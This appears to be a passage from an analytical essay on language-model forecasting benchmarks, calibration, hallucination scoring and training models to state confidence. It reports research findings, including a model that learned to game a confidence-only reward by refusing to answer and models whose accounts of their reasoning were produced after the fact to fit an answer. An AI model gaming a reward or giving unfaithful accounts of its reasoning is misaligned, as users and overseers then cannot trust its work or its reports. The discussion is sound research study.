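Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters had little time for each question and did not work in teams. The AI systems have also answered different questions. One superforecaster notes in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that so many AI systems compete that some will do well by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison gets less reliable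 as the human scores age.

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20.03 points per question (95% confidence interval 11.41 to 28.63), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In the newest results, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, well within what chance would produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

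Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, the site's open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten spots. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Most of these are specialized systems built around language models. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. In May 2026, ordinary models without such additions were still far behind the professionals on Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In November, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models were about six months behind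 the specialized systems.

### Copying the market

A forecaster can get a good score on market questions by repeating the market price. When GPT-4.5's prompt included the price, its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and it gave the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. A copied price is often a sensible credence, because it pools what many traders know, but it is no evidence that the model could have reached that credence from its training data.

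*The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test is strict because, among so many forecasters, some will beat the price by luck. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a little-known group, finds that leading models added almost no information to the price, while superforecasters did add some, though the superforecaster result rests on one round of forecasts. Both analyses suggest that scores on market questions exaggerate how much models infer for themselves.

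### Why the results differ

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because some questions are more predictable than others. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (December 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. That looks much worse than GPT-4.5's 0.101 on ForecastBench, although GPT-4.5 is the older model. The paper compares the 0.227 with scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters, but those also come from different questions. A calibrated forecaster who is 96% sure of every answer scores 0.038, and one who is 65% sure scores 0.228, even if both made the best possible use of the evidence.

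Base rates matter for the same reason. A forecaster can often look up how frequently share prices rise or incumbents win, but would find it much harder to estimate how often a claim like the one about GTP turns out to be true, because that depends on how someone chose the claim. CUSP and the biology questions both penalize a model for assuming that specific hypotheses are usually false, though this is reasonable outside those tests.

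Forecasting systems also have more evidence because they can search current news, whereas SciPredict's models had only the description of an experiment and what they had learned in training. Access to older documents may not make up for the lack of current news. In CUSP, giving GPT-5.4 a search tool limited to pages from before its cutoff barely changed its yes-or-no score on later events (from 53% to 49%) or its accuracy in choosing the approach (from 82% to 77%). The tool helped with earlier events, but for those it could find the paper itself.

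Combining forecasts gives specialized systems a further advantage. For *n* forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ with an average of *p̄*, and an outcome *y*,

(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The average forecast's Brier score is therefore never worse than the average of its members' scores, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. If three models give an event 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and it happens, their scores average 0.117, but their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. The average forecast can still score worse than the best member, and weak members can make it worse. On Metaculus, the ten best bots lost to the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08.

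How able a model appears depends on the format of the question. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions, nearly every model got fewer right. GPT-5.4 usually recognized the successful approach among CUSP's four options, but when it had to propose one itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real one. A model may give the true answer more credence than three listed alternatives without being able to think of it. The alternatives may also be easy to reject, since another language model, GPT-4o, wrote them.

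Developers can also train a model on thousands of resolved questions about current affairs. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 on its own forecasts that had beaten the human crowd's, and combined it with a news search. The system's Brier score was 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues rewarded a model with 14 billion parameters for accurate forecasts on resolved market questions. They report that it matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated. The biology study shows that the same approach can work in science when there are many similar experiments to learn from. Unusual experiments like those in SciPredict have few precedents, so a model has less chance to learn how often its predictions about them are right.

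Ordinary forecasting questions don't test some supported claims. One of Alexander's examples is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party can win, so nobody will see what would have happened if the other had won, and a single outcome can't show whether the model's answer was right.

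## Honest reporting of uncertainty about unseen facts

Someone who asks a model whether Tommy Lawton was older than Nina Foch and gets the reply "yes, 80%" usually has no market price or later outcome to check it against. They might want the number to be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They might also want it to match the model's own credence, as a sincere person's stated confidence does (assuming that models have credences). And they might want to know whether the model recalled the comparison from a document, derived it from the two birth years or guessed. A reply can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others.

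### Calibration, sincerity and basis

Suppose a model makes 100 comparisons like this one. For 50 of them it can retrieve both dates, and it has a credence of 0.9 in its answer. For the other 50 it can't retrieve both, and its credence is 0.5. If these credences are accurate, about 70 answers will be right. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer is then calibrated, although none of its reports matches its credence.

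Sincere reports can be badly calibrated. If a model has a credence of 0.99 in every answer and says "99%", its reports match its credences even if only 70% of the answers are right.

A model can also correctly explain the basis for a guess but give the wrong probability. It might truthfully say that it is guessing from how old-fashioned the names sound, then report 90% confidence when its credence is 60% and such guesses are right half the time.

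The basis for a credence matters because it affects how a listener should use it. Take the claim that a certain bus passenger was right-handed. A model with no information about the passenger should give it 0.9, the base rate. A listener who already knows that nine people in ten are right-handed starts with odds of 9 to 1. If they mistake the model's 0.9 for separate evidence of the same strength, they will multiply their odds by 9 and get 81 to 1, a credence of 0.988, although they have learned nothing new. They would not make this mistake if the model had added that it was using the base rate.

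Keeling and Street point out that a model can be calibrated by imitation. Suppose its training text includes thousands of replies from a doctor whose diagnoses are right 80% of the time when the doctor says "about 80%". A model that reproduces both the diagnoses and the numbers will be calibrated, whatever its own credences are. But if the model has to make its own diagnoses, and still says "about 80%" when only half of them are right, it is overconfident.

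An experimenter could detect imitation by changing the information in the model while keeping the question the same, for example by disrupting its internal encoding of Foch's birth year. If the model's stated confidence falls, it depends on that information. If it stays at 80%, the model may just be reproducing what people tend to say about such questions.

An easier check is to ask for the model's confidence in several ways. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 this way on 99 trivia questions. The confidence that the models stated along with their answers was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet. The researchers then kept each answer fixed and asked again for its probability in equivalent words, or asked for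 the probability that it was wrong. The stated probabilities moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers they crossed the 80% mark.

DeepSeek's confidence also depended on when it was asked. The probabilities it gave along with its answers were close to calibrated. When a second message asked how likely the same answers were to be true, its estimates averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. A single fixed credence for each answer cannot explain both sets of estimates. The study is small, with only eight or nine mistakes per model, but it suggests that the confidence a model reports depends partly on how it is asked.

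A model's account of how it reached an answer may be even less reliable. Lehmann and colleagues found that models often settled on an answer and then produced figures to fit it, so a model's claim that it compared two dates can be false even when its answer is right. Researchers could partly test such accounts with invented facts. If they wrote every document about a character called Russ, they would know which claims about him the documents state, and could count how often a model says it recalled a claim that no document contains. It would be harder to tell whether a model that says it derived a claim actually guessed, because that depends on what happened inside the network.

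### Evidential closure and stated credences

Bouyamourn (2023) makes a stricter proposal that does not use numbers. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, he argues that a model should output only claims it has evidence for, or paraphrases of those claims, a condition he calls evidential closure. Two sentences are paraphrases if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so a paraphrase of a true sentence is always true.

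Bouyamourn starts from the fact that a model generates text that is probable given the corpus and the prompt. If the facts were different but the corpus and prompt were the same, the output would be the same too, so nothing guarantees that it is true. A corpus containing only true sentences would not guarantee this either, because a model can write a new sentence that resembles true ones without meaning the same as any of them. The argument proves that falsehoods are always possible but, as Bouyamourn acknowledges, not that they are common.

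He suggests a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. A program first collects a body of evidence, such as an online encyclopedia, and learns paraphrases of its sentences. A language model then writes a candidate answer. The program prints the answer if it paraphrases something in the evidence, and otherwise prints "I don't know."

Under the alternative norm, a model may make claims it has never seen, as long as it states its credence in them. The table applies both norms to three such claims.

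| Claim | Evidential closure | Stated credence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawton was older than Foch (entailed) | "I don't know" | "97%, from their birth years" |
| Millford lies on a river (supported) | "I don't know" | "95%, because most towns with such names do" |
| A stranger was born on 3 May (arbitrary) | "I don't know" | "1 in 365, since it could be any day" |

Evidential closure seems too strict in Lawton's case. The comparison does not paraphrase either birth year, or both together, since it would still be true if Lawton had been born in 1920. Bouyamourn treats each sentence as referring to a single fact and leaves combinations of facts to future work. But he also describes a faithful model as one whose evidence entails its output, so allowing consequences as well as paraphrases would fit the spirit of his proposal. The program would then have to check whether the output follows from the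 evidence, which no program can do in general.

The definition of a paraphrase raises a puzzle about mathematics. Every true sum is true in all possible circumstances. If the meaning of a sentence is just the set of circumstances in which it is true, then 48,271,936 + 70,615,208 = 118,887,144 is a paraphrase of 1 + 1 = 2, and a model may assert it without adding the numbers. Bouyamourn's formal version avoids this result by linking each sentence to its own fact, but then the larger sum is no longer a paraphrase of anything in the evidence.

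The strictness of evidential closure is most harmful for claims that the evidence supports but no document states. No document states whether a recession will happen next year, so a model would have to answer "I don't know" to every forecasting question. It could still report the evidence, such as how many towns with names ending in "-ford" are on rivers, if a document gives the count. But the user, who has often read much less about the subject than the model, would have to draw the conclusion.

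For the stranger's birthday, the two norms hardly differ, since a credence of 1/365 tells the user little more than "I don't know" does.

Evidential closure lets a user trace every claim to a source, which is the best argument for it. Stated credences are also easily lost, since someone who reads "Millford is on a river, 95%" may repeat it without the number, and Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust a precise number too much. But a source can be wrong, and a model restricted to geology textbooks from 1930 could deny continental drift outright and would have no way to express doubt. Bouyamourn accepts that his method makes a model faithful to its evidence, and that its output is true only if the evidence is.

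It seems best to combine the norms. A model could reserve unqualified statements for claims that have a source, and state its credence and basis for all other claims. This keeps much of the protection that evidential closure offers without discarding what a model can infer, but how well it works depends on how accurate the credences are.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Developers could train models to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to compare models mostly discourage it. On a typical test, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a credence of *p* in its best answer can expect *p* points for giving it, so it always does at least as well by guessing. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing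 still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but it might still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite containing falsehoods. The paper argues that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

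Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, an error costs three points. A model with a credence of 0.8 gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a credence of 0.7 loses 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of two points for this threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile above a credence of two thirds.) At *t* = 0.9, an error costs nine points.

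Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold, *t*. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers whenever its credence exceeds 0.6 will score higher than a more cautious one when the penalty is small and lower when it is large. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check it by varying *t* and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model for a probability.

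Threshold scoring rewards a model for knowing when it is likely to be right, but doesn't require it to report whether it recalled, derived or guessed the answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and an error in a prescription can do more harm than one in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to fit the penalty to each use, and argue that even arbitrary thresholds are fair if everyone knows them.

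### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a widely used test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. Models may decline to answer, and the main score neither rewards nor penalizes refusals. According to Artificial Analysis, a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it. This is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

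The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers when it lacks the right answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

In November 2026, results accompanying Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some developers have lowered their models' rates quickly. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss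 of accuracy. Comparisons over time are rough because the test may have changed.

A model's rate does not show how much it knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate but the second-highest accuracy on the test.

How much a user should care about the rate depends on how much harm an error would do them. Suppose one model gets 60% of the questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest, so that 23.6% of its answers are wrong. Another gets 50% right and guesses on 4% of the rest, so that 2% are wrong. (The accuracies are invented.) The first model scores higher if errors carry no penalty, but with the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*), the second scores higher at any threshold *t* above about 0.32.

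A wrong answer may also come from a confident but mistaken memory rather than a guess. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 1,000 questions, answers 600 with a credence of 0.9 in each answer, and declines the other 400. It will get 540 right and 60 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 60/460, or 13%, even though it had good reason for every answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% may therefore be close to what an honest model should score. A rate of 4% could reflect excellent self-knowledge or too much caution, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

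Tests that reward models for abstaining when unsure now count towards at least one prominent ranking. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of the overall index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. If these weights apply directly to the two percentages, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, gets half of the rest wrong and abstains on the others gains from another guess only if that guess has more than about a 77% chance of being right. This threshold is high, but the two measures make up only 15% of the index.

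### Training a model to state its confidence

A model that states a probability is more useful than one that only answers or declines, since users can apply their own thresholds. Researchers can train models to do this by reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule like the Brier score that gives the best expected result for stating the true probability. In a method called RLCR, Mehul Damani and colleagues reward an answer with stated confidence *c* by

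reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 2*c* − *c*², and a wrong one costs *c*². If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is 2*qc* − *c*². This is highest when *c* equals *q*, and the highest value is *q*². The model gains by stating its true chance of being right and also by finding an answer with a better chance.

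This reward is closely related to threshold scoring. Suppose a model faces a test at every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, and answers whenever *t* is below *c*. The points can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, without changing the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns *c* − *c*²/2 and a wrong one loses *c*²/2. Doubling these gives the reward above. So training with this reward is like preparing a model for a user whose threshold is unknown.

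Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with the same reward on factual questions. Accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence) fell from 38.3 to 4.9 percentage points. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, compared with 0.230 for a model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. The share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

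Guo and colleagues argue that this training does something close to making models report a credence they already had. Before training, the internal state from which the confidence is read indicated high confidence for both right and wrong answers. After training, it indicated low confidence for many wrong answers, while the rest of the model's internal representations changed little. They conclude that training sharpened an existing signal. That is plausible, but the same changes might appear if the model had learned a new rule of thumb about which questions are hard.

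Models can also state their confidence before they answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, had a model attempt each training question several times and rewarded it for stating a confidence close to the share of attempts that succeeded. Stating this number takes only about ten tokens, so a program can pass a hard question to a better model without waiting for an answer.

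A number that a model states before answering measures its chance of answering correctly, rather than its credence in a particular answer. Suppose a model is asked whether Lawton or Foch was older, and it names Lawton in six attempts out of ten and Foch in the other four. Lawton was older, so the model is right 60% of the time and should say "60%" before every attempt. But 60% can't be a sensible credence in both answers, since only one of the two can be the older.

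When Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then only for confidence, it learned to avoid answering. Asked to find a missing number in a simple vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. This earned a high reward because a model that always fails can predict its success rate perfectly. The researchers fixed this by rewarding accuracy and confidence together, applying each reward only to the part of the reply it concerned.

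A third method has the model flag doubtful steps while it is still reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns an average of 7*p* − 2 points without the marker and 3.5*p* with it, so the model should use the marker when *p* is below about 0.57.

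On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%, leaving about two fifths without a warning. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but partly because the original model often failed to give a final answer in the required form. The marker is useful because it can appear before the model gives its answer, when a program can still look up the missing fact. A user who sees it next to Foch's birth year also learns that the answer relies on that year and that the year should be checked.

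### Unfamiliar kinds of question

Training a model to report its uncertainty requires questions with known answers, and mathematics is a convenient source because a program can check the results. A model that has learned to consult its own credence should also state sensible probabilities about history or films, but learning which mathematics problems tend to be hard will not help it there. How well the training carries over to other subjects is therefore some evidence of which the model learned.

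The table shows models that practised only on mathematics. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on eight other sets of questions, mostly about facts. Li and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models of similar or smaller size on two sets of factual questions. The last column gives the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

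| Model and method | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other questions | Right ranked above wrong, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 34 → 14 | 47 → 31 | 66% → 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR with preparation | 34 → 9 | 47 → 18 | 66% → 71% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, confidence first | 77 → 9 | 72 → 9 | 53% → 71% |
| 3 billion parameters, confidence first | 54 → 9 | 66 → 14 | 57% → 73% |
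| 7 billion parameters, confidence first | 52 → 10 | 58 → 26 | 63% → 69% |

Calibration improved on unfamiliar questions in every case, though usually by less than on mathematics. But an overconfident model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence. The last column better measures whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, this ability improved by ten points on mathematics (from 72% to 82%) but only three on the unfamiliar questions. Igoe and colleagues found something similar when they tested their trained models on a new kind of biological data.

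The Brier scores show how little the trained confidence can be worth. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B got 44% of the unfamiliar questions right. Stating "44%" every time would have scored 0.246, while the model's own numbers scored 0.311, which is worse. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to state its confidence first also did worse than a constant on factual questions, with 0.24 compared with 0.21. The two smaller ones did better than a constant. (A user could not choose the best constant without knowing the model's accuracy on such questions.)

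Transfer to programming questions was uneven too. Calibration error fell from 41 to 9 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but barely changed for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 30 to 28.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the confidence levels that models state before reinforcement learning begins. At that point, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. A model learns only from the responses it produces during reinforcement learning. If it states a certain confidence with probability π, the pressure to state it more or less often is proportional to π, so training can hardly increase the use of a number that the model almost never states. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but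 its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their preparation, called CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values. They collected 50 attempts at each question and gave each attempt a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own result (1 or 0). If 40% of the attempts succeed, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, averaging 0.4 across all attempts. The model then practises on equal numbers of examples of each target, copying the reasoning only from right answers. With this preparation, the model's Brier score on unfamiliar questions improved from 0.311 to 0.232, slightly better than always giving the same confidence.

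Most of these unfamiliar questions have answers that some document states, so they test transfer to new subjects more than transfer to unseen propositions. HotpotQA comes closer to testing the latter, because its questions require combining facts from more than one article. A small Gemma model trained with RLCR gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only 60% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 77% on ordinary factual questions. The preparation raised the 60% only to 63%. One small model is limited evidence, but its confidence seems least informative when the answer has to be derived.

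Well-calibrated confidence in each step of a task does not determine the chance that the whole task is right, because that chance also depends on how errors at different steps are related. Suppose a model correctly gives each step of a two-step derivation a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, both steps are right 81% of the time. If the errors always occur together, the figure is 90%, and if they never do, it is 80%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied models carrying out tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averages over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.
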